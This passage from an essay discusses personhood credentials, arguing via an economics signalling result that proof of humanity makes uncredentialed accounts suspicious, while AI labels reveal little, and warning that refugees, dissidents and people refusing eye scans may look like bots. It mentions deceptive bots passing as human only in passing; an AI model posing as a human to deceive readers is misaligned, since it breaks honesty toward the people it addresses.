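The same logic works in readers' favour when only people can get the label. Adler and colleagues borrow a result from economics that if people with something good to show can prove it, most will, and silence begins to look suspicious. A credential lets people prove they are human, so on a site where nearly everyone has one, an account without it stands out. Readers learn much less from a missing AI label, because honest people and deceptive bots both lack it. But it is fair to suspect an account without a credential only if everyone who wants one can get one.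 Until then, refugees, dissidents and people unwilling to have their eyes scanned will be among those who look most like bots.
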